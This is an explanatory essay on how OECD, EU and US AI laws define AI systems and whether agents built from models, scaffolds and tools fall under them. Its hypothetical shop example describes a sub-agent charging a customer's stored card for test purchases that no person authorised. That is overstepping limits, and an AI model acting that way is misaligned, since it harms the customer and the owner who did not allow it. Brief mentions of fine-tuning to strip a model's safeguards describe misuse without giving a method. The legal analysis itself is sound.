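# How AI laws define what they regulate, and whether agents assembled from tools are covered

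## What an assembled agent is made of, and how a law decides what it covers

AI law is the body of statutes and regulations that governments have written specifically for artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act, the broadest such law, in 2024, and several US states, including California and New York, have passed narrower ones. Nearly all of these laws open with definitions, which matter because a company has no obligations under a statute whose definitions exclude its product.

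Much of the vocabulary in AI laws suits a program that takes one input and returns one output, such as a score, a label or a paragraph of text. Many of the most capable products are now agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools with little human involvement. An agent is often assembled from a model that one firm trained, software that another firm wrote and tools from other sources. Whether a law covers the assembled agent, and who then has to comply, depends on which of those parts the law's definitions cover.

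### One task, step by step

The central part is the AI model: a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until they turn inputs into useful outputs. A language model's output is text, which it produces one word fragment at a time. Left to itself it emits an answer and stops. Everything that makes it carry on, and lets it touch anything outside the conversation, belongs to the ordinary software around it, the scaffold. (Many engineers say "harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some writers use "scaffold" for what developers put together beforehand and "harness" for what runs afterwards, but the two blur in practice, since the software keeps rebuilding the prompt as it goes.)

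In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) follows one small job through Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The job is to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

1. **Goal.** The user types the request. The scaffold wraps it in a much longer prompt, which contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder. The user's sentence comes last.
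2. **Plan.** The scaffold sends all this to the model, which runs on a server elsewhere. The model returns some reasoning about the job. Codex also offers a tool for updating a task plan, so a "plan" here is just more text, in a set format.
3. **Tool call.** The same response contains a request to run a command that prints the README. The model has not opened any file at this point. It has emitted a line naming a tool and the arguments for it, which is all that a tool call is, as *Inference after coding agents* (2026) also explains.
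4. **Result.** The scaffold recognizes the format, runs the command on the user's machine and adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt.
5. **Next step.** The scaffold sends the whole prompt back, longer than before, and the model produces another request. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when a response contains no tool call, only a message to the user that the diagram is in place.

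In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The scaffold sends the entire history again with the complaint attached, because the model has no other access to the earlier exchange. *Phronix* (2026) makes the general point that a model keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt. When the history gets too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues the task.

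Longer-term memory usually works in a similar way. The scaffold stores text in a database, looks up relevant pieces later and pastes them into the prompt. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how public bodies define agents, stresses that the model's weights stay frozen in a standard deployment. So an agent can get noticeably better at someone's job over a month without any change to the model inside it.

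Sub-agents need little extra code, because a scaffold can start a second loop with its own instructions and a narrower job, wait for the final message, and treat that message as another result. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists spawning sub-agents, handing over work and choosing a model for each subtask among the scaffold's ordinary functions. It also describes OpAgent, a web-browsing agent that divides its work among a planner, a "grounder", a reflector and a summarizer. Such roles may use the same model with different instructions, or different models. With several models, the scaffold also has to select which one acts at each step, as *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) points out. A system in which several models pass work to one another is a pipeline.

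### Which parts come from training, and from whom

*SIA* (2026) draws the line between the trained part and the rest in a way that is handy for legal purposes too: the scaffold is every part of the agent that is fixed code or fixed text, and the model is the part with weights. The line is slightly less clean once tools come in, since a tool may have a trained model of its own inside (a search engine, say, or an image recognizer). For the Codex example it comes out roughly like this:

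| Part | Trained, or ordinary code and text? | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained | OpenAI by default, but the user can point the scaffold at another compatible server |
| Loop and standing instructions | Code and text | OpenAI, which publishes the code; the user can add instructions |
| Command-running and planning tools | Code | OpenAI, bundled with the scaffold |
| Web search | Code, perhaps with trained parts | Whoever operates the model's server |
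| Weather forecasts | Code | An outside tool that the user connects |
| History of the task | Stored text | Builds up during use |

According to Bolin's account, Codex's restrictions on file and network access apply only to its own command-running tool, and outside tools have to enforce their own limits. This matters for regulation because no single company necessarily controls everything an agent can do, even in a product that carries one company's name.

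Other agents split the parts differently. The code-editor company Cursor has its own scaffold. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of how well agents can train other models, used scaffolds from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alongside OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with models from many suppliers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. The index covers prominent, general-purpose products, mostly from large or well-known developers, so the finding may not hold for the many smaller products. But at least among prominent products, a few firms train the models and a larger number build on them.

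The abilities of assembled agents have changed quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures them by "time horizon", the length of task at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it, METR's staff time skilled people on each of a set of tasks, then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent running on GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

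A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, not by how long an agent can work unattended. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that the tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are tidier than most real work. Still, even a couple of hours of an expert's work is a lot to hand over to something whose legal status is unclear. The measurement also applies to a model combined with a scaffold, which METR chooses and adjusts before the main test begins. A law based only on the model therefore accounts for only part of what METR measured.

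### Weights, fine-tuning and training compute

Some laws focus mainly on the model, so it matters how people obtain and alter models. Many companies keep their models' weights private and rent out access. The customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets text back. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Once people have copies, the original developer has no practical way to recall them.

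The most common alteration is fine-tuning, which is training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. It can teach a model the style of a law firm's letters, or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can take little computing power, and the "person" doing it may itself be an assembled agent. *PostTrainBench* gave each agent a small open-weight model, a target test and ten hours on one data-center chip, and left the agent to do the training. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5, inside Anthropic's own scaffold, worked on a Google model with about four billion weights.

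Legislators who want to single out the largest models usually count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into the training. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a language model at

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in the training data.

A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is a little below 10^25, the level above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and well below the 10^26 in the California and New York statutes. A single high-end chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so ten hours of fine-tuning on it adds at most about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.0004% of the EU threshold.

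### Four questions

To find out whether an AI statute imposes duties on someone for a given product, a lawyer works through four questions, roughly in this order.

**What kind of thing is it?** A statute covers a product only if the product fits a category the statute names, such as "AI system", "AI model" or "automated decision-making technology". Most statutes don't name "agent" as a category. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in any major treaty, statute or regulation, so the law covers agents as AI systems, if it covers them at all.

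The non-binding definitions don't agree either. An expert group of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries whose definition of AI many legislators have borrowed, reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents, according to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. Osmond and Jego criticize EU bodies for drawing the same distinction, arguing that one model in a loop can do harm on its own if it has permission to change a live database. That seems right, since the README agent edits files with a single model. Their claim that autonomy doesn't come in degrees is less convincing. Codex has a setting for when the agent must ask before it runs a command, and changing that setting changes how much happens without a human, even though the loop stays the same.

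**Does it meet the trigger?** Most statutes impose their serious duties on only some of the systems they define, and the trigger is mainly use or size. The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose falls in a listed sensitive area or if it is a safety component of a regulated product. An agent sold to rank job applicants is therefore high-risk, while one sold to tidy documentation is not, even if both use the same model and nearly the same code. Size triggers are based on training compute, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue.

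**Who is the responsible party?** Duties fall on people and companies, so the statute has to say which ones. The EU AI Act's two main roles are the provider, who develops a system or model (or has it developed) and markets it under their own name, and the deployer, who uses a system in a professional capacity. An accounting firm that buys a finished agent is clearly a deployer. A firm that rents a model, writes a scaffold and sells the result under its own brand looks like the provider of the system, while the model's maker remains the provider of the model. Osmond and Jego argue that the two roles collapse when a deployer runs somebody else's open-weight model in a loop and connects it to a database. "Collapse" is probably too strong, since the Act has rules under which a person who changes a system enough can become a provider, though how much change is enough is a separate question.

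**Does an exemption apply?** A product that meets every earlier test can still be exempt. The EU AI Act, for example, excludes military systems and those built solely for scientific research, and it waives some documentation requirements for some openly licensed models.

Meeting a law's definition of AI does not settle what the law requires. A spam filter that learned from examples is an AI system under the EU AI Act, but its maker has almost no duties because spam filtering meets none of the Act's triggers. Likewise, a statute can define AI broadly enough to include agents without imposing any duties on the people who build or run them.

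Lawyers call a definition under-inclusive if it misses things the law was meant to cover, and over-inclusive if it covers things the law was not meant to. One definition can be both. Suppose legislators worry about software that takes harmful actions, and write a rule for the most advanced models. The rule covers an enormous model that only writes text for a human to read, but not a smaller, older model that runs in a loop with write access to a database. Osmond and Jego draw this contrast, and call the current instruments both overbroad and under-inclusive. The remedy depends on which part of the law creates the gap. If a dangerous agent is left out because its model falls below a compute threshold, widening the meaning of "AI system" won't bring it under the law.

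### Three hard cases

The four questions are easiest to answer when one company trains a model, builds a product around it and sells that product for a stated use. Three common arrangements don't fit this pattern.

The simplest case is an agent built on a rented model. A small company pays for access to a large developer's model, writes a scaffold that gives the model a browser, a payment account and a memory, and sells the result. The company has never trained anything or held the model's weights.

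Someone with no connection to the original developer can also fine-tune an open-weight model. They download the weights, train them further for a few hours, perhaps removing the safeguards, and post the new version for anyone to use.

The last is a pipeline of several models. One model might plan, another write code and a third check the results. Each might come from a different supplier and fall below any size threshold, and the capability that worries a regulator may appear only when the models run together.

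## The OECD definition of 2019 and 2023 and the US laws that copied it

Many AI statutes define what they cover using some version of the OECD's definition of AI. The OECD's member governments agreed on it in May 2019, as part of a recommendation on AI policy, and rewrote it in November 2023. The recommendation is not binding by itself, but it matters because legislators copied its definition. *Lineage Entries*, a set of expert commentaries on legal definitions of AI by Custis, Walker and colleagues, lists many who did. It also cautions that judges generally apply the words of their own statute, whatever the OECD meant by the original.

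The rewrite kept the definition's outline but altered nearly every part of it:

| Part | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | the same |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | can "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
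| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD revised its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* again in May 2024 but did not change this definition, so writers who refer to the "2024 definition" mean the 2023 wording.

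### What the edits were for

The change to objectives matters most for agents. In a note on the revision, the OECD explained that a system can have objectives that nobody wrote into it. A self-driving car may contain rules about traffic lights without stating that it should protect lives. A language model gets many of its aims from imitating human text and from people's ratings of its answers. The OECD's *What is AI?*, which summarizes its 2024 explanatory memorandum, adds systems whose objectives nobody fully knows in advance, such as a recommender that gradually learns what its user likes. The change can make a difference only when an agent's goal comes from somewhere other than a person. It doesn't affect an agent like Codex when it adds a diagram to a README, because the user typed the objective.

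The new verb, "infers", excludes less software than it might seem to. The 2019 text required only that a system be able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which plenty of ordinary software does (a payroll program decides how much tax to withhold). The OECD said it made the edit to bring out the role of input, which can come from people or machines. A system infers when it computes an output by passing an input through one or more models. The memorandum also applies the word to the building stage, when a developer derives the model from data, and it counts models that people write by hand as well as trained ones. The OECD concedes that no clear line separates AI from other programs.

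Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, a commentator in *Lineage Entries*, objects that the 2023 text borrows terms from machine learning and uses them confusingly. Her objection seems fair for "infers", because engineers normally use "inference" for running a finished model, and the memorandum has to extend the word to cover training.

An assembled agent easily meets the inference test. Its model infers at each step of the loop, and the file contents and search results that the scaffold feeds back are input from a machine. A scaffold that a company distributes without a model is a harder case, because it arguably infers nothing until somebody connects one. The memorandum says that people typically build an AI system by combining one or more models, which suggests that the user creates the AI system by connecting the model, perhaps without noticing.

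In 2023 the OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text, images and video, though it also regards content as technically a subset of the older outputs. The addition of "such as" may be more useful for agents. The 2019 list of outputs was closed, while the 2023 list gives examples, so a lawyer no longer has to fit each tool call under one of the listed outputs. In practice a tool call would fit under either version, because a request to delete a file, for example, is a decision as well as a piece of text. Replacing "real" with "physical" matters even less. The OECD did so because "real or virtual" implied that virtual environments aren't real. An agent's changes to a database, for example, have real effects.

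The definition's second sentence, on autonomy, only describes how AI systems differ from one another, so a system with little autonomy still qualifies. The OECD dropped "designed to operate with varying levels" because readers might take it to mean a single system whose autonomy changes over time, which the drafters hadn't intended. Codex is that kind of system, since its user can change how often it stops for approval, but neither version leaves it out. (The EU AI Act combines the old phrase on autonomy with the new wording on inference.)

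The 2023 definition added adaptiveness. The OECD meant systems that keep changing after release, such as speech recognition that adjusts to its owner's voice, and the memorandum usually associates the term with systems that keep updating their models. A standard agent, which improves through stored notes rather than retraining, barely counts as adaptive in that sense.

That does not affect coverage, but it could affect how a regulator tests agents. According to the memorandum, later adaptation can invalidate whatever a developer showed about safety at release. The developer would need assurances for all future versions of the system, under every possible sequence of data, although automated testing during adaptation can ease the problem. Agents create the same problem without retraining, because a new tool or a year of accumulated notes can change what an agent does. A regulator who checked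 only for changes to the model would miss these changes in behavior.

### An agent that gives goals to other agents

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to find out why October sales fell and to fix what it can. The agent decides to look into failed payments. It starts a second agent and gives it a written goal to find and repair the payment fault. The second agent then sets its own goal of making test purchases and charges them to a customer's stored card.

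Under the 2019 text, it is natural to treat the whole arrangement as one system. The owner defined its objective and the other goals are steps toward that objective, so the definition covers it. The memorandum was written for the later text, but it supports this reading. It says that although some systems develop sub-objectives and set objectives for other systems, a system's objectives and development can always be traced back to a human.

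A lawyer could instead treat the second agent as a system in its own right. On a literal reading, the 2019 text leaves that agent out because its goal came from a machine and was not "human-defined". A company could then avoid the definition by putting another layer of software between the person and the action. That result would be absurd, and a court would probably resist it. The text covers any system that *can* work toward human-defined objectives, and the second agent would accept an instruction from the shop owner as readily as one from the first agent. Still, the argument exists, and it gets stronger as the goals move further from anything the owner had in mind, as with the objective of charging a customer's card, which no person defined.

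Custis and Walker, writing separately in *Lineage Entries*, both think that "human-defined objectives" describes agents poorly. Their criticism of the wording is reasonable, but the mismatch probably matters little in practice, because most agents still start from a person's request.

The argument no longer arises under the 2023 text. The second agent's goal is explicit because it is written in the agent's prompt, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. The test purchases also serve an objective, whether or not the agent ever stated it. The definition covers the arrangement as one system and would also cover each agent separately.

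However, the 2023 text gives no way to tell whether the shop owner is running one AI system or two. If there are two, supplied by different companies, a law that places duties on whoever developed "the system" could make different companies responsible for the same card charge.

Walker proposes a different fix for US federal law, changing the wording to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". That would cover the second agent and keep the reference to humans in the definition, which has some appeal if the law's aim is to hold people responsible. But lawyers would have to argue about how indirect a connection can be and still count.

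### What the memorandum leaves to legislators

The memorandum describes a very wide category that includes both simple and complex systems. According to the memorandum, a simple system can still carry risk, even if its safety is easier to demonstrate. An AI system can contain one model or many, so a pipeline of several models is also covered.

The OECD therefore expects that legislators may need to add criteria to narrow the definition when they use it in a specific context. Some uses, such as decisions about public benefits, may raise more serious concerns than others, but the definition itself does not treat an agent with access to a company's bank account as a more serious concern than a spam filter. The OECD also deliberately left out liability. In its view, humans are ultimately responsible for harm, but each country has to decide which people are liable.

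### The 2019 wording in federal law

Congress copied from the OECD's 2019 definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The Act refers to a system that works toward "human-defined objectives", and the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter (2024) has the same words. Congress replaced the OECD's sentence on autonomy with a longer one, under which AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models" automatically, and "use model inference to formulate options for information or action". Federal law included inference almost three years before the OECD definition did.

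This definition fits an agent fairly well, since a tool call is an option for action. The requirement to abstract perceptions into models is harder to apply. A company that rents a model and writes a scaffold never does this, because the model's developer already did it during training. The sensible answer is to consider the system's whole history, including the training. Companies have had little reason to contest the point, since the chapter mostly creates government offices, advisory bodies and research programs.

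President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted the definition on October 30, 2023, nine days before the OECD replaced the wording. The order also defined "AI system" separately, to cover software, hardware, tools and other products that operate "in whole or in part using AI". An assembled agent was therefore covered in full, including its scaffold, if any one component used AI. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the statutory definition is still in use. Walker counts six executive orders by the two presidents that include it.

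An older federal definition, which Congress put in a 2018 defense act, also survives. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* entry reproduces it as a list of alternatives. The first includes any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", and the last mentions an "intelligent software agent". Walker calls this definition outdated, with some reason, since other alternatives refer to systems that think or act like a human. He also suggests that Congress broadened the law in 2020 by dropping the words about human oversight. But those words excluded nothing, because a system that didn't meet them could still qualify under another alternative. They also describe an agent better than the text that replaced them. The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum M-25-21 still refers to the 2018 definition.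 Walker considers that an error, but it may make agents easier to cover.

### The 2023 wording in California, Texas and Colorado

By the spring of 2024, California legislators were using both versions of the OECD definition. In its analysis of *AB 2885* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists twelve bills from that session that defined AI. Eight referred to "human-defined objectives" (the OECD's 2019 phrase), two used versions of the 2023 text, and two described AI as imitating human intelligence. Another 25 bills used the term without defining it. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had one bill with the 2019 wording and another, AB 2885, with the 2023 wording.

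AB 2885 was meant to end the confusion by giving California one broad definition that later bills could narrow for their own purposes. The OECD's memorandum recommends a similar approach. The governor signed the bill on September 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Bill (AB-2885)* timeline.

California dropped the OECD's list of outputs and its reference to adaptiveness. It also wrote "engineered or machine-based" instead of the OECD's "machine-based", apparently following the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The committee liked the addition because some researchers hope to compute with living tissue, which might not count as a machine. NIST's definition, from January 2023, omitted "human-defined" ten months before the OECD did.

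The third change concerns autonomy. The enacted text, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers a system "that varies in its level of autonomy". Read literally, this requires each system's autonomy to vary, which is close to the reading the OECD had just tried to prevent. A defendant could claim that a system with fixed autonomy isn't AI. That argument would probably fail, since the committee explained in its 2024 analysis that the definition should include AI at various levels of complexity. In any case, it wouldn't help the maker of an agent with adjustable approval settings, because that agent's autonomy does vary.

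The committee noted that some AI can determine its own objectives, and California adopted the wording "explicit or implicit" objectives. This choice could matter in court because *California AB 316* (2025) uses the same definition. The law bars civil defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose the customer whose card the second agent charged sues the shop owner in California. AB 316 uses the 2023 wording, so the owner can't argue that the second agent wasn't "artificial intelligence", and that the bar therefore didn't apply, because it got its goal from another machine. Under the 2019 wording the owner could have tried that argument, though it was never strong. The customer still has to prove the rest of the case. AB 316 affects anyone who uses AI, with no size threshold or list of sensitive uses, so its reach depends more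 on the definition than that of most statutes does.

Texas adopted the OECD wording only in the final version of House Bill 149. An earlier version defined an AI system by its technique, as "machine learning and related technology that uses data to train statistical models". That describes the trained part of an agent but leaves the status of the scaffold unclear. The final law, in force since January 1, 2026, covers any machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs "for any explicit or implicit objective" (Texas Legislature, 2025). It doesn't mention autonomy or adaptiveness. An assembled agent easily fits this definition because the law refers to the system as a whole.

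The Texas Legislature also defined a developer as a person who develops an AI system that is available in the state, whether for sale, on lease or free. A small company that writes a scaffold around a rented model and sells the result in Texas therefore seems to be a developer, even though it trained no model.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state replaced in 2026, had nearly the same sentence as the final Texas law.

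For most agents, it makes little difference which OECD version a legislature copied, because a person types a request, a model infers what to do, and the result affects a computer or the world. The 2023 wording more clearly covers cases where software sets the goals, which will presumably become more common as people hand longer jobs to groups of agents.

### How the OECD fits agents into its definition

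The OECD's February 2026 paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* collects existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI and matches their features to the parts of the 2023 text. According to PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, all 18 sources that the paper reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are typically actions. Autonomy is also common. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness appear often but not always. Inference also appears often, though many sources only imply it. Only four sources mention data or input.

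The mapping confirms that agents are AI systems in the OECD's sense. It is less helpful for distinguishing them from other AI systems, because the parts of the 2023 text leave out some of the features that matter. The OECD describes an AI agent as using tools as needed to reach its goals, yet none of the parts concerns tools. Tools could be put under influence on the environment, but that part would cover both an agent that can read a database and one that can erase it, and a regulator would surely want to tell them apart. The mapping therefore supports Osmond and Jego's complaint that legal definitions overlook tool permissions and the code around the model.

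The paper does make two distinctions that the 2023 definition lacks. It separates autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, which involves forming goals independently and reasoning over the long term. A thermostat has some autonomy but no agency. It also describes four levels of autonomy in action:

- The system recommends, and only a human decides whether to act.
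- The system proposes an action and carries it out if a human approves.
- The system acts unless a human stops it.
- The system acts with no human involvement.

A legislator could base a rule on these levels, for instance by requiring more safeguards for an agent that acts without approval. But an agent's level often depends on a setting. A coding agent that asks before running each command is at the second level, but it can reach the fourth if its user turns approvals off. The two agents in the shop example could also be at different levels. A law that used the levels would have to specify whose settings count and when.

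The paper leaves several subjects for later work, including accountability, the technical structure of agentic AI, and a classification of systems by features such as autonomy and access to tools. The OECD's separate term for several coordinated agents, "agentic AI", doesn't settle who is accountable for the group either. Seven months later, the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) used interviews with organizations that develop and use agents. The interviews should help show how these systems work in practice, but the 2023 definition remains the OECD's formal one and still has no separate category for agents.

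## The EU's definition of an AI system and where an agent ends

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in one sentence, Article 3(1), which closely follows the OECD's 2023 text. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, confirms in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that a product must meet this definition before it can count as high-risk. The Commission has also issued guidelines on the definition itself. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the most official interpretation available to companies and national regulators.

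In these *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Commission divides the sentence into seven elements:

| Element | The Commission's reading | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | Hardware and software, including quantum and even biological computers | Yes, but all software meets it |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement | Yes |
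| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Self-learning that changes the system's behavior during use | No |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer encoded, or that arise from training data or use | Yes, but rarely in dispute |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Developers built the system with machine learning or logic-based techniques | Yes, and the main test |
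| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output | Yes, but most software has some |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Effects on objects, digital spaces, data flows or other software | Yes, but rarely in dispute |

The Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition, but the condition excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that waits for someone to enter the inputs still qualifies if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Codex therefore meets the condition even if its user approves every command, because the model composes the command. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), Poretschkin and Naeven point out that conventional software would also meet it if autonomy only means running without human intervention, so the condition can't distinguish AI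 from other programs.

The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the definition covers an agent whether or not its accumulated memory counts as adaptiveness. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, count it, and so does the law firm Bristows. Their reading is plausible under recital 12, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles and help courts interpret them. The recital refers to self-learning that changes a system's behavior, and an agent's stored notes can change how it behaves.

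The other elements of the definition fit agents with only minor difficulties. The Commission describes explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes, which doesn't quite fit a request typed by a user, but it also accepts implicit objectives that arise from a system's interaction with its environment. It treats a suggestion that a human will evaluate as a recommendation, and one that software applies automatically as a decision. Turning off Codex's approvals would therefore change its recommendations into decisions, but the definition covers both.

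### The inference test

The remaining element of the definition is inference. Recital 12, like the OECD's memorandum, uses the word both for producing outputs and for deriving models or algorithms from data while developers build the system. The Commission gives more weight to the building phase. In practice, then, whether a system infers depends on whether people wrote out the steps from input to output or an AI technique produced them.

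The definition covers two families of technique. In machine learning, a system learns from data, as a spam filter does from emails that people labeled. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, software draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts encoded, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. Recital 12 excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

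The second family is hard to reconcile with that exclusion, because people wrote the rules in a medical expert system too. The difference seems to be that an expert system works out conclusions its developers didn't write down, while an ordinary program carries out the steps they specified. This distinction is hard to apply, because the Commission includes sorting, searching and matching among the operations with which a knowledge-based system can "reason", but later excludes databases that sort and filter. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), which predates the guidelines, puts a system that decides asylum cases by human-defined rules outside the definition. A regulator could now call the same system an expert system and include it.

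*Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how to help practitioners classify their systems, found that users often had difficulty telling whether a system met the definition in Article 3(1). The tests took place before the guidelines came out, but it isn't obvious that the guidelines would have helped much.

### The exclusions

The Commission lists four kinds of software that may fall outside the definition:

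- Basic data processing, such as a database query for last month's customers, a standard spreadsheet or a dashboard of sales figures.
- Classical heuristics, meaning hand-written rules of thumb, as in a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by formula.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.
- Aids to mathematical optimization, such as a trained model that speeds up part of a weather simulation, or one that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate its bandwidth.

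Basic data processing and heuristics fit recital 12's exclusion reasonably well, since people wrote the rules. Simple predictors and optimization aids can involve learning from data, so the Commission gives a different reason for excluding them. It says they may infer "in a narrow manner" but have limited capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their output. It excludes simple predictors expressly because of their performance. It adds that many years of established use can indicate that an optimization aid does no more than basic data processing.

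The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, calls this reasoning strange in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that how long people have used a method is irrelevant to whether the method infers. It also finds a contradiction between recital 12, under which the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, and the Commission's description of models that can infer but don't go beyond it. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, objects that many AI tools only solve optimization problems, and that the exclusion of physics-based systems appears to depend on a subjective view of their purpose. The satellite example supports this. The Commission excludes a trained traffic predictor that performs about as well as established methods, which suggests that the same kind of model could count as AI if it performed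 better.

There is a reply to be made on the Commission's behalf, which is that a test of technique alone also gives odd results. The first draft of the Act had a list of techniques that included general statistical methods, and critics objected that it would cover a lot of conventional software. Poretschkin and Naeven's own experiment illustrates a different problem. They grade systems by how far data shape the route from input to output:

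- At level 0, people fix everything.
- At level 1, data set the numbers in a fixed formula.
- At level 2, data select among alternatives that people have listed.
- At level 3, data construct the rules themselves, as in a decision tree.
- At level 4, data also determine how the system represents its inputs, as in large language models.

They then built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 borrower records. For one, an algorithm chose the factors to include and the cut-off points (between income bands, for example). For the other, the researchers chose them by hand. Both then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each factor and combines them into a probability. The automated scorecard reached level 3 and the manual one level 1, so the first could be an AI system and the second not. Yet given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, each scorecard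 gave the safer borrower the better score about 85% of the time.

An applicant refused a loan would find the legal difference between those scorecards hard to understand, which is some reason to consider more than technique. But it doesn't justify the Commission's criteria, because the age of a method has no more to do with the applicant's interests than the technique does.

The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so whether its definition of an AI system covers logistic regression matters to lenders. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025), reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. The resulting paragraph mentions linear and logistic regression in a garbled sentence about speeding up optimization. ICCL takes it to exclude regression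 only in that context. The legal blog Data Protection Report, in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), thought the exclusion could free many lending and insurance systems from the high-risk rules, which the industry would welcome. Poretschkin and Naeven consider both including and excluding logistic regression arguable.

CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, an advocacy group, opposes leaving regression-based systems out of the high-risk list, because these systems can seriously affect people's access to credit, insurance or welfare. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) relays a related concern that if a public register of government algorithms adopts the Act's definition, and that definition leaves out rule-based automation, the register will omit some risky systems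 for scoring people or deciding their eligibility.

### The test applied to the parts of an agent

Most parts of Codex fail the inference test on their own. The scaffold and the command-running tool only follow steps that programmers wrote, and the stored history is only data. The amount of code makes no difference. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine, which can be extremely complex without inferring how to decide its outputs.

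The model passes easily because it is at the top of Poretschkin and Naeven's scale. But a model by itself is not an AI system under the Act. Recital 97 requires further components, such as a user interface.

A model combined with its scaffold meets the EU's definition of an AI system. Recital 12 excludes only systems based on rules defined "solely" by people, and in an agent a trained component chooses every action. Poretschkin and Naeven reach the same result with their own rule, that the part with the most inference sets the level of inference for the entire system. A court might not want to apply that rule everywhere. A payroll program doesn't obviously become an AI system because its help window contains a chatbot that has no influence on anyone's pay. That difficulty doesn't arise with an agent, because the trained model chooses its actions.

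A scaffold could also meet the EU's definition without a language model. Some scaffolds might use a small trained model to decide which larger model gets each job, and that would count as machine learning. It is less certain whether a scaffold with a planning engine that searches for a good sequence of steps would qualify, because the Commission lists search methods among the logic-based techniques but also excludes classical heuristics. A scaffold that runs the usual loop probably becomes part of an AI system only when somebody connects a model, as under the OECD's text.

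### The Commission's answer on agents

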